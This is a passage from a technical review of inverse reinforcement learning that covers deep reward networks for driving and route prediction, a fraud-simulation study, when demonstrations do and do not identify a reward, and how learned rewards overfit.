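| Multi-scale network | 65.4 | 0.200 | 21% |

The distance column gives the modified Hausdorff distance. This measure averages the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other, repeats the calculation with the paths swapped, and keeps the larger average.

The multi-scale network did best on all three measures. Its NLL was 12.7 lower per clip than the hand-made map's, which, at 50 to 60 grid steps per clip, made each recorded step about a quarter more probable on average. Some of this gain may come from the scale of the costs. Doubling every reward on the commute map doesn't change the best route, but it raises the motorway's share from 60% to 82%. A designer who wants a planner to find good paths has no reason to tune the scale for the best probabilities, and Wulfmeier and colleagues do not report rescaling the hand-made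 costs.

The last column doesn't depend on the scale. Wulfmeier and colleagues drew artificial paths that ran into obstacles, set each network's threshold so that it accepted none of them, and counted how many real clips the same threshold rejected. A few difficult collision paths can therefore determine the result. The pooling network rejected every real clip, although it predicted driving almost as well as the standard network. The number of clips was probably small too, because the other three percentages match 7, 15 and 16 out of 34. If there were 34 clips, the multi-scale network rejected only eight fewer than the hand-made map.

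Wulfmeier and colleagues also tilted one lidar's data by 1°, which shifts its height readings by about 20 cm at 12 m. Flat ground then appears to have a large height variance where the two lidars overlap. The hand-made map rejected 97% of drivable clips, and the multi-scale network rejected 53%. The network seems to have been trained on data with the same fault, so it could learn that people drive over ground that looks like this. A sensor knocked out of alignment after training would be a harder test.

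The study's main weakness is its random split between training and test clips. The test set was a random 5% of the clips, but consecutive clips overlap by 50–60%, according to Wulfmeier's thesis, so more than 99% of test clips would share ground with at least one training clip. This overlap helps the learned reward but not the hand-made map. A test on streets that were absent from training would have been much more informative. The comparison also didn't include a linear reward, so we can't separate the benefit of using a neural network from the benefit of learning from demonstrations.

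### Starting from a hand-made cost map

The visitation difference gives the network little guidance about places that neither the drivers nor the model visit. *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016) therefore trained the network in two stages. The network first learned to reproduce the hand-made cost map, which provides a target for every cell and needs no human labelling. It was then refined on the demonstrations in the usual way, but with lower learning rates and early stopping to avoid erasing what it had learned in the first stage.

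The refinement can correct mistakes that the network copied from the hand-made map. This version of the map marks a cell as an obstacle if the heights in it span too wide a range, so it can wrongly block a steep slope or an underpass (where the laser hits both floor and ceiling) and fail to block stairs. If people drive up a slope that the copied map blocks, the visitation difference there is positive and the reward rises. If the copied map leaves stairs open, the model plans routes over them that nobody drives, so their reward falls.

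Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on the Milton Keynes data with shorter clips, so the NLL values are not comparable with the earlier ones:

| Cost map | NLL per clip | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Network, random starting weights | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Network, pretrained on the hand-made map | 46.8 | 0.182 |

Most of the improvement in NLL came from learning from demonstrations. Pretraining added little to it but had a larger effect on the distance from the recorded path. Pretraining also helped the network tell drivable clips from collisions. The network became nearly as reliable as the hand-made map when it classed a path as drivable, and it rejected far fewer paths that people had driven.

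There is much less evidence on rare situations. Wulfmeier and colleagues show cost maps for stairs, bollards, grass, an underpass and a slope. The pretrained network marks the slope as passable and the stairs as an obstacle, and its boundaries are cleaner than those of the network that started from random weights. But they show only one scene of each kind and don't report how often the network gets such places right.

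All the learned maps also show obstacles beyond about 13 m ahead of the vehicle, where the demonstrations end. Wulfmeier presents this as a safety benefit, because the length of the clips controls how far ahead the vehicle relies on its sensors. But the maps poorly describe what the drivers wanted at that distance, since the drivers usually drove over that ground a few seconds later. Testing on clips of the same length can't reveal this error.

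The journal article *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2017) combines the gridworld tests, the driving results and the refinement of the hand-made map. It reports the same 120 km and 25,000 trajectories, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Planning to a limited horizon

The Milton Keynes maps have 10,000 cells each. The road network in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* has about 200 million states, which makes full soft planning expensive. The Google researchers replaced it with receding-horizon inverse planning (RHIP), which considers many alternatives near the driver but only the best route further away. For a horizon of H steps, it works as follows:

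1. A shortest-path algorithm finds the total reward of the best route from each state to the destination.
2. Starting from these values, the program applies the soft Bellman equations H times.
3. The model follows the resulting soft policy for H steps and then takes the best route for the rest of the trip.

On the commute map with its fitted rewards, the best route from Elm Street is worth −1.10. With H = 1, the driver at home compares this with 0 for the motorway and takes the motorway 75% of the time. With H = 2, the soft value of Elm Street accounts for both bridges and rises to −0.41, so the driver takes the motorway 60% of the time, as under full planning.

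Changing the horizon H turns RHIP into several older methods. With H = 0, it always takes the best route, as in maximum margin planning if the rewards include the margin. With H = 1, it is the exp Q* model, and with no limit it is maximum-entropy IRL. Any finite horizon avoids the infinite soft values that loops can cause.

RHIP computes the gradient by comparing expected visits before and after each recorded turn, as in the earlier method for the likelihood loss. With full planning on a road map, this reduces to the ordinary visitation difference.

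A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than full maximum-entropy planning. The Google researchers suggest that people may weigh many alternatives for the next part of a trip and approximate the rest. That is plausible, but the gain in accuracy was small. With the best form of reward, RHIP matched 50.3% of driving routes and full planning matched 50.1% (p = 0.051). For mopeds and scooters, RHIP led the next-best method by 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.122). The researchers call both differences significant, using a threshold of 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05, and argue that their p-values are conservative because all methods share the same test routes. The shorter training time is a stronger reason to limit the horizon than the gain in accuracy.

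### Where the gain in route accuracy came from

The demonstrations were trips by Google Maps users over two weeks, with separate dates for training and testing. The inputs for each road include its predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and type. A predicted route counts as correct only if it matches the driver's route completely. The main baseline is travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

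Worldwide, the share of driving routes that matched rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned costs to 49.6% with RHIP, which is the 16% relative gain in the paper's headline figures. The headline 24% relative gain for mopeds and scooters comes from a test in only nine metropolitan areas.

The researchers compared several forms of reward in those nine areas. One ignores road properties and gives each connection between two road segments its own adjustable reward, with a penalty that keeps most of these adjustments at zero. The table shows exact route matches under RHIP, and its parameter counts are for a worldwide model.

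| Reward | Parameters | Driving | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned costs | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One reward per connection | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus one reward per connection | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For driving, replacing the linear reward with a network added 0.7 percentage points. Replacing it with a separate reward for each connection, essentially a very large table, added 3.7, and adding the network to those separate rewards gained another 1.0.

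Some facts about a road aren't in its features, as with the two bridges on the commute map. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive correction for that stretch and stopped sending drivers on a long detour. A table of such corrections works here because the test trips use the same roads as the training trips. Even the models that used only road properties did worse outside the training region.

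An exact match depends only on the model's best route, so a model can score well on it while assigning poor probabilities. In the driving test, the separate rewards found the right route more often than the linear reward, but their NLL was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the linear reward. Combining the separate rewards with the network lowered the NLL to 2.9. The choice between these models depends on whether we want to recommend one route or forecast traffic on all of them.

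Another problem is that all the demonstrations come from people who had navigation switched on and were shown a suggested route as they drove. Some of what the model learned as a preference may have been compliance with earlier suggestions. The researchers list noisy and suboptimal routes as a limitation, but they do not mention this problem.

Google gives two reasons for preferring a reward to a cloned policy. A policy stored as a table needs separate entries for every destination, while one set of rewards works for all of them. Google can also compute the rewards in advance and use a fast route-finding algorithm to answer each request. These are good engineering reasons, and predicting trips to many destinations is a harder test than the one in Milton Keynes. But a neural policy could take the destination as an input, and without a comparison we don't know how well it would have predicted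 the same trips.

### Off-road vehicles, docking and radar

A state on these maps is a position and doesn't include speed, which matters for a heavy vehicle that can't turn sharply when moving fast. Adding ten possible speeds in each of two directions would multiply the number of states by 100. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula, 2024) avoids this by using a two-stage network that Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 for predicting the paths of off-road vehicles. The first stage extracts features from a map of the surroundings. The second combines them with the vehicle's current velocity and outputs a reward map. The rewards can then depend on speed while the planner still works only with positions.

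The docking study is entirely simulated. A vessel has to reach the nearest free bay out of eight, four of which are occupied. The network trained on 500 trajectories generated by a path-planning algorithm called RRT*, not by people, although the paper describes the behaviour as human-like. Vijayakumar and colleagues tested on another 50 trajectories but report no accuracy figures or comparison with another method. In the few pictures they show, the predicted paths mostly lead to a free bay. The network's inputs include maps of the goal, so there may not have been much left to infer.

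The radar method from Feng and colleagues learns a separate reward for each of an expert's intentions. This is sensible if the expert switches between aims, but it makes a match with recorded behaviour weaker evidence for any one reward, because a wrong reward can go unnoticed if another reward accounts for the same actions.

### Payment fraud and a comparison with cloning

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes a cloned policy. The study uses real records of about 26 million payments by 1.3 million users from Ant International, a payment company. Each demonstration is a sequence of payments that ends in fraud. The state is the history of payments and their outcomes, and the action is the next payment, including the card, device, amount and waiting time. After training, the model generates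 artificial fraud sequences, while a program adapted from the company's risk-control system simulates whether each generated payment succeeds. He and colleagues add these sequences to the training data of fraud detectors.

In this study, the policy is a neural network, but the reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Some features combine an outcome with a response, such as switching cards on the same device after a rejection. The study is therefore evidence about IRL in general, not about neural rewards.

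In a 30-day online test, adding the generated sequences raised the share of all fraud found in the riskiest 2% of payments from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector, and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and avoided US$9,738 in losses. But the test only compared adding these sequences with adding none, so it doesn't show whether IRL works better than cloning.

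In the offline tests, the cloned policy had the same network and chose from the same kind of candidate payments. The table shows how generated sequences changed each detector's AUC, in percentage points. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random fraudulent payment above a random legitimate one.

| Detector | Cloning | IRL | IRL without combined features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's production detector | −0.14 | +0.39 | −0.26 |
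| TabFormer | +0.09 | +0.33 | +0.24 |
| GraphSAGE | +0.68 | +0.88 | +0.59 |
| XGBoost | −0.20 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

IRL beat cloning with all four detectors, although the differences are small. For XGBoost, repeating real fraud examples worked even better, at +0.11. The measure is also indirect, because a sequence can help train a detector without resembling what a fraudster would do next.

IRL also had the advantage of extra training. Its policy started as a clone and then trained further on simulated payments, which could account for some of the improvement. The last column shows the results when He and colleagues removed the combined features from the reward but kept the policy's inputs and the extra training. IRL then did worse than cloning with two of the four detectors, including the one in production. Extra training alone therefore can't explain IRL's advantage with those two detectors,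 and the form of the reward made the difference. A reward network could learn combinations like these from the separate features, as it did for left turns on four-lane roads. He and colleagues kept the reward linear so that fraud analysts could trace each score to particular features.

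## Which rewards the demonstrations can and cannot determine

A model can predict recorded behaviour well and still have the wrong reward. To see how much of this problem would remain with unlimited data, suppose we know the expert's policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why it is reasonable to treat the policy as known. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with some probability, so if every state can be reached from every other, the observed frequency of each action in each state converges to the expert's policy as the recording gets longer.

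### Potential shaping

Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds a state's potential to the expert's reward when the expert enters the state and subtracts it when the expert leaves.

Shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. To prove this, subtract Φ(s) from the old values Q and V, and check that the results solve the soft Bellman equations for r′:

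r′(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − Φ(s) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a) − Φ(s)) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The policy depends only on the difference between Q and V, so the potential Φ(s), which shifts both by the same amount, cancels. When γ is below 1, the soft Bellman equations have only one solution, so the shifted Q and V must be that solution and the policy is unchanged. If trips end at a goal whose value is fixed at 0, Φ must also be 0 there.

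We have already met an example on the commute map. The weights 0 and −0.27 fit the driver's trips exactly as well as +0.13 and −0.08, and potential shaping turns the first reward into the second:

| State | First reward | Φ | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | −0.76 | 0 |
| Motorway | 0 | −0.76 | +0.76 |
| Elm Street | −0.55 | −0.76 | −0.17 |
| Each bridge | −0.55 | −0.38 | −0.17 |
| Office | 0 | 0 | 0 |

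Every route gains 0.76 in total, so the driver's choice between them stays the same.

### All the rewards that fit one policy

Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the soft Bellman equations give

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The expert's policy gives us the first term but no information about V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward under which π is soft-optimal and v is the soft value. Setting v to zero everywhere gives log π, the reward that earlier made IRL equivalent to behavioural cloning.

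Two of these rewards, with soft values v₁ and v₂, differ by potential shaping with Φ = v₁ − v₂. So when the transitions and the discount factor are fixed, even perfect knowledge of the policy determines a state-action reward only up to shaping. For example, with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 10 are the values of v, one for each state.

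Econometricians proved an equivalent result much earlier for their closely related choice models. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Magnac and Thesmar with the 2002 proof.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Along a trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), so shaping changes the expected return of every policy from a given start state by the same amount. Every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The behaviour of a perfectly optimal expert reveals less because, except in very small problems, two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently.

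### When a state-only reward is determined

A reward network that receives only a state's features can't represent most shaped rewards. Shaping keeps a reward independent of the action only if γ E[Φ(s′)] is the same for every action in each state s. On a deterministic map, Φ must then be equal at all states one move away from s.

Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state leads to both of them in one move, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If all states are linked, Φ must be constant, so shaping only adds the same number to every reward. They prove that, for deterministic transitions and γ below 1, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

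The 2015 gridworlds meet this condition. An agent can stay in its cell or step to a neighbouring one, which links each cell to its neighbours and, through them, to the rest of the grid. So there was a well-defined reward to recover in the transfer tests on these grids. If the agent had to change cells at every step, the grid would split like a chessboard, with every move going from one colour to the other. With γ = 0.9, we could then subtract 1 from the reward of every white cell and add 0.9 to that of every black cell without changing the policy.

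When transitions are random, an extra condition is needed, and it is sufficient for each state to have at least as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. The earlier example of a lucky demonstration does not meet this condition because its expert had two actions but three possible next states, so the gap between the rewards of the risky action's two outcomes could grow without changing the policy.

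The undetermined constant, like any constant reward, matters only when episodes vary in length. On the commute map, adding 0.5 to the reward of every state before the office would lower the motorway's share from 60% to 48%, because a bridge route passes through one more state. The theorem covers a different case, in which the constant is also added to the finished state, so the driver keeps collecting it after she arrives. It is risky to learn a reward from recordings of fixed length and then use it in a task that the agent can end early. The recordings don't determine the constant, which could make the agent finish quickly or never finish in the new task.

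### Two routes and a shorter map

The simplest map on which the linking condition fails has two corridors. From the start, an expert can reach the goal through A₁ and then A₂, or through B₁ and then B₂. She takes the first route four times as often as the second. With γ = 1, we can infer only that the total reward on the first route is higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A reward of ln 4 at either A₁ or A₂ would explain her behaviour perfectly.

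Now suppose a new map keeps only the first state of each route, so that A₁ and B₁ lead straight to the goal. The two explanations no longer agree:

| Reward (zero elsewhere) | First route, old map | First route, new map |
|---|---|---|
| ln 4 at A₁ | 80% | 80% |
| ln 4 at A₂ | 80% | 50% |
| −ln 4 at A₁ and 2 ln 4 at A₂ | 80% | 20% |

Moving ln 4 from A₁ to A₂ is shaping with Φ(A₂) = −ln 4. Nothing else is one move away from A₁, so A₂ is not linked to any other state and its potential can take any value. We could therefore continue the table in either direction, and even unlimited data from the old map would put no limit on the new prediction.

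If the expert could also cross from A₁ to B₂, the demonstrations would show whether the expert valued A₁ or A₂. An expert who valued A₂ would go straight on 80% of the time, while one who valued A₁ would cross half the time. The demonstrations would still not determine the rewards of the first states relative to the second. We could still add the same number to both first states and subtract it from both second states, but this would not affect the prediction for the new map. A particular prediction can therefore be reliable even when the demonstrations do not determine the whole reward.

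### Does a neural network make the ambiguity worse?

There is a reasonable argument that it does:

1. Rewards that differ by shaping fit the expert's policy equally well.
2. A more flexible class of rewards contains more of these equivalent rewards.
3. Training therefore chooses among them by its starting weights and its regularisation, which have nothing to do with the expert.
4. Equivalent rewards can make different predictions on a new map.

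How well a neural reward transfers would then depend partly on chance details of training. The shaping proof establishes premise 1, and the corridors establish premise 4.

The corridors also illustrate premise 3. Suppose each of the four states has its own adjustable reward, and all four start at zero. The visitation difference is then +0.3 at A₁ and A₂ and −0.3 at B₁ and B₂. Each training step raises the two A rewards and lowers the two B rewards by the same amount, so training stops with a reward of about +0.35 at each A state and −0.35 at each B state. With these rewards, the model predicts that the expert will take A₁ on the new map 67% of the time. If the reward of A₁ had started at 1 instead, the same training would have made the prediction 77%. Very weak weight decay would restore the 67%, but only because it penalizes large rewards.

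Premise 2 needs qualification. Suppose that the inputs are a state's position along its route (1 or 2) and an indicator for the first route. A linear reward must give the first route the same advantage, ln 2, at each position, so it always predicts 67%. A network can let the two inputs interact and could produce any row of the table. The network's reward is therefore more ambiguous, but the demonstrations don't support the linear answer any better than the others. If the expert cares only about A₁, the linear model is wrong, and no amount of data from the old map would reveal the mistake.

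The choice of inputs often matters more than the flexibility of the network. Suppose instead that the only input is whether a street runs past a park, and that only A₁ does. A₂, B₁ and B₂ then have identical inputs, so even the most flexible network has to give them the same reward. The network can fit the expert only by giving the park street a reward ln 4 higher than an ordinary street's, and it predicts 80% on the new map.

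Shared features can also help when every state in the corridors looks different. If A₂ runs along a river, for instance, the expert's choices between a riverside street and an ordinary one at another junction would show how much she values the river. The network would then have to assign the rest of the ln 4 to the park.

Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features makes fitting easier but doesn't significantly change the problem. This is true if the features distinguish every state and the reward can be any function of them, but not if states share features, as they do in most applications. Shared features can narrow down the rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, but they lead to the right one only if the expert's reward depends on those features. If she likes A₁ for its smooth surface, a reward based on the park feature will still predict 80% on the shortened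 map, but it will be wrong about a park street with potholes.

The number of weights in a network also makes the problem look larger than it is, because many settings of the weights compute the same reward. For example, we can swap two hidden units, or double a rectified linear unit's input weights and bias and halve its output weight, without changing the reward of any state, even on new maps. Training can end at any of these equivalent settings without affecting predictions, so only settings that produce different rewards matter for transfer.

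Two networks can also differ in ways unrelated to shaping. They can agree on every state of the training map and disagree about a type of street that it lacks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when an agent can reach very different states in the training environment and the new one, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some functions over others.

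### Inputs that add ambiguity

Some reward networks, such as the one in Feng and colleagues' radar study, also take the action and the next state as inputs. The action input lets the network represent every shaped reward again, and the next-state input adds another source of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to state W or L with equal probability. A bonus of 5 for landing in W and a penalty of 5 for landing in L cancel on average, so they don't affect the expert's choices. On a new map where the same action leads to W 90% of the time, they would add 4 to its expected reward.

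Skalse and colleagues prove that when the transition probabilities of a state and action change, then for any value we choose, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that state and action that expected reward in the new environment. Skalse and Abate extend the result using a distance between rewards that ranges from 0 to 1. If the transitions differ in even one state, two rewards that fit the same expert's behaviour can be at distance 1 in the new environment.

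A change of discount factor has the same effect, because shaping with the old factor γ₁ doesn't cancel under a new factor γ₂. It leaves behind an extra reward of

(γ₁ − γ₂) E[Φ(s′)]

If the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98, a potential of 1,000 in some state leaves a bonus of 10 for entering it, which could easily outweigh the rewards the expert cares about.

These are worst cases. A network with weight decay is unlikely to learn a potential of 1,000 that it doesn't need to fit the data, and the result about transition probabilities relies on rewards that depend on the next state. The cases still show that guaranteeing transfer requires assumptions about the reward or more varied data, and that more demonstrations of the same kind are not enough.

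### Several environments or discount factors

Watching the expert in a second environment is the most direct remedy. Cao and colleagues consider two experts who have the same reward but face different transitions or discount the future at different rates. Each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of an unknown soft value. Setting the two formulas equal eliminates the reward and leaves one linear equation for every state and action, with two unknown values per state. If the actions have sufficiently varied effects, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. More precisely, the condition is that whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

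w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. (The tildes mark the second environment.)

In the corridors, adding demonstrations under a second discount factor is enough to predict behaviour on the shorter map. An expert with γ = 0.5 would take the first route 67% of the time if the ln 4 were at A₁ and 59% if it were at A₂, because the reward at A₂ arrives one step later. The general condition fails here because the expert makes only one decision, but the two policies still determine how much better A₁ is than B₁, which is enough to predict behaviour on the shorter map.

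Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may be very sensitive to errors in the estimated policies. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, an error of less than 0.2 percentage points in the estimate of how often one expert takes the first route would shift the inferred reward at A₂ by about 1. The discount factors have to differ substantially, and we have to know both. We also have to assume that the two experts have the same reward function, which is more plausible for one driver on two maps than for a patient driver and an impatient one.

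A deadline can provide similar information. If an expert has a fixed number of steps, her policy changes as time runs out, and near the end it depends more on immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that these changes can determine even a state-action reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and we know the value of the final state. On a deterministic map where the expert can wait at the start and reach every state within d moves, d + 1 steps are enough. For a 32×32 grid with the start in a corner, that is 63 steps. But we would need a separate policy for each step, which requires many more recordings.

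### Fixing the potential by assumption

Econometricians usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, the anchor action. In a well-known study of bus maintenance by Rust, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. If the anchor action a_s has a reward of zero, its soft Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, a_s] − log π(a_s | s)

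V is the only unknown in this equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. Once we have V, the earlier formula gives the reward of every other action.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction. The model can still fit the same behaviour, but the anchor selects one potential. If the anchor action's true reward varies from state to state, setting it to zero everywhere gives a shaped version of the true reward, which may predict badly in a new environment. Replacing an engine at a known price is a good anchor, but few states in a driving problem have an action whose reward we know in advance.

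Adversarial IRL tries to learn the potential instead. The function f in its discriminator is the sum of a reward g(s) and a shaping term γ h(s′) − h(s), and Kang sets out the conditions under which g recovers the expert's reward. The expert's reward must depend only on the state, transitions must be deterministic, every state must be reachable in one move from some state, all states must be linked, and training must reach its exact equilibrium. Then f equals log π, and comparing it with the soft Bellman equation gives

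(g − r)(s) − (h − V)(s) + γ (h − V)(s′) = 0

for every move from s to s′. Linked states must have the same value of h − V, so h − V is constant everywhere and g equals the true reward plus a constant.

These are essentially the conditions under which any state-only reward is determined, so adding the extra function doesn't pin down the reward any further than training a state-only reward network with exact planning. In the corridors, g could still put the ln 4 at either A₁ or A₂. Random transitions add another problem, because h(s′) depends on where the expert lands and log π(a | s) does not. An exact equilibrium may therefore not exist. Kang describes a later variant that removes this mismatch by replacing h(s′) with its expected value, but the reward is still determined only if the actions have varied enough effects.

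### Experts who are not soft-optimal

All these results assume that the expert is soft-optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that when this model is wrong, the learned reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly in the original environment only if the sole mistake is the weight on entropy. An expert who values entropy twice as much as the model assumes behaves exactly like a soft-optimal expert with half the reward, so we would infer half the true reward, which ranks policies the same way.

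Assuming the wrong kind of randomness can make the inferred reward wrong. On the commute map, a driver with no preference among the three routes takes the motorway half the time if she follows the older exp Q* model. Fitting a soft-optimal model to her choices would assign the motorway route a reward ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than either bridge route.

The exp Q* model works for more kinds of expert if we only want the learned reward to have the right optimal policies. The expert then only has to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The simulated expert in the 2015 gridworld tests roughly met this condition. Soft-optimal experts don't always meet it. If the motorway route were worth 0.1 more than each bridge route, a soft-optimal driver would still start along Elm Street 64% of the time, because it leads to both bridge routes.

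Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this even under the weaker standard, and for any model with the usual invariance to potential shaping and to reward changes that average to zero over next states.

They also prove that a small error in the policy can correspond to the largest possible error in the reward. For example, an expert who values one of two otherwise equal routes at +0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who values it at −0.01 takes it 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour is nearly identical, but they rank the routes in opposite orders. The distance measure ignores the size of a reward, so it counts this as a complete reversal, even though either expert loses only 0.01 by choosing the wrong route. The theorem still rules out any general guarantee that a model that is nearly right about behaviour is also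 nearly right about the reward.

People probably violate a more basic assumption too. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t. This can reverse their preferences as time passes. Their example is a gym membership that costs 1 to buy, followed by exercise that costs 16 and then benefits worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile in advance:

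−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An optimal planner with exponential discounting would buy a membership and then go home only if buying it were rewarding in itself. A model that assumes such a planner would therefore infer that she enjoys buying gym memberships.

Changing the model's discount function doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that when an expert discounts non-exponentially, her behaviour generally isn't enough to identify even the optimal policy. It is also less clear what "optimal" should mean for her, since she wants different things when she buys a gym membership and when she decides whether to exercise.

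## Overfitting the demonstrations

The identifiability results assume that we know the expert's policy exactly. In practice we have a limited number of demonstrations, and a flexible reward function can overfit them by capturing chance patterns along with the expert's preferences. More demonstrations reduce overfitting, but they don't resolve the ambiguity in the reward.

The commute map has both problems. The driver took the north bridge three times and the south bridge once. A driver with no preference would split four trips at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time, so the split is very weak evidence of a preference. Without weight decay, a network whose inputs distinguish the bridges would still give the north bridge a reward ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than the south bridge. With 400 bridge trips, the typical error in this difference would be only about 0.1. But potential shaping would leave the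 two mileage weights undetermined however many trips were added.

### Places with almost no visits

If neither the expert nor the model visits a state, its reward depends entirely on what the network has learned from other states.

A soft-optimal model occasionally visits every reachable state, but these rare visits do little to correct errors in the learned reward. Suppose a detour is worth 10 less to the driver than her usual route, so she takes it about once in 22,000 trips. If the learned reward for the detour is 5 too high, the model takes it once in 150 trips and the expected loss rises by less than 0.007. If it is 5 too low, the loss rises by 0.0002. These differences are too small to detect with any realistic set of demonstrations. But if roadworks close the usual route, an error of 5 could make the model choose the wrong detour almost every time.

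Tens of thousands of further trips would eventually correct this error, but they would not help with a type of street that the map lacks, where the network has to extrapolate. A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear, so its reward continues in a straight line once the inputs are far enough outside the training range. If the reward rose with the speed limit between 20 and 40 mph, the network might give a 70 mph road a very high reward, although the demonstrations contain no evidence that the driver would like it.

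### Options the expert never took

Training keeps lowering the reward of a state that the model visits and the expert never does. Suppose two streets lead to the office and all ten recorded trips use the first. If the first street's reward is higher by x, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−x))

This loss keeps falling as x grows, so the best fit gives the second street a reward of minus infinity. A soft-optimal driver takes every option sometimes, so her reward for the second street must be finite. Even a driver who uses the second street for 20% of her trips has an 11% chance of taking the first street on all of ten trips.

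Training never reaches infinity, so the learned value of x depends on when training stops. If each street has its own adjustable reward and the step size is 1, x is about 7.6 after 1,000 steps and 14.5 after a million. The false obstacles just beyond the end of the recorded clips in Milton Keynes probably have the same cause, since the model's paths could extend past where the clips ended.

### Chance outcomes

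When transitions are random, minimizing the min-max loss also fits the reward to the expert's luck as if it were a preference, as in the earlier example of a lucky demonstration. If the expert has some control over the outcome, the loss usually has a minimum, but the reward at that minimum can be far from the true reward.

Suppose an expert reaches state W 60% of the time after action A and 40% of the time after action B. Otherwise she lands in state L, which has a reward of 0. W is also worth 0 to her, so she chooses each action half the time. In 100 demonstrations she would reach W 50 times on average, but 55 times would not be unusual. To match 55 visits, the model has to choose A 75% of the time, which requires a reward of 5.5 for W.

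The likelihood loss uses only her choices. If she happened to choose A 55 times out of 100, an equally ordinary result, this loss would give W a reward of 1.0. Her choices are random too, so chance affects both losses, but here the min-max loss is about five times as sensitive to it.

### The distractor test

Irrelevant inputs make overfitting easier because some of them will match the expert's choices by chance. Suppose a driver chooses between two streets at each of ten junctions and has no preference. We describe each street by a few random numbers. With one number per street, a linear reward can fit all ten choices only if she always took the street with the higher number or always took the one with the lower, which has a probability of 1 in 512. With five numbers, the probability that some weighted sum fits every choice is one half, and with ten it is one. A network with enough hidden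 units needs only one number per street, because it can assign any reward to each of the 20 streets.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested for overfitting on Objectworld by adding features that had no effect on the reward. Both their network and GPIRL performed well, but the network overfitted slightly more as the number of these features grew. They attributed this to the network using its capacity to fit the noise. GPIRL's adjustable feature relevances may have helped it overfit less.

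The paper omits the figures for lack of space, so we know the direction of the difference but not its size. The network was also small and trained with weight decay, so we can't infer from the result how a much larger network would have done.

### When the reward is completely free

Overfitting is worst when the reward can be any function of the state and action. Rewards of the form log π(a | s), which give every state a soft value of zero, turn IRL into behavioural cloning. This is the second part of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence theorem (2026), and it holds for a finite set of demonstrations as well as for the expert's true distribution.

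*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reaches the same solution by maximising the likelihood subject to the soft Bellman equations. Without further restrictions, the logarithm of the cloned policy is already an optimal reward.

Training an unrestricted reward network is therefore a slow way to do behavioural cloning. In a table, the cloned policy is the expert's recorded action frequencies in each state. An action the expert took on three of her four visits to a state gets a reward of log 0.75 ≈ −0.29. An action she never took there gets minus infinity, which the theorem excludes by requiring bounded log-probabilities. The demonstrations don't determine any rewards for a state she never visited.

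Any advantage of IRL over cloning on the map used for the demonstrations must come from restricting the reward. The advantage seems to have come from this restriction for two of the detectors in the payment-fraud study.

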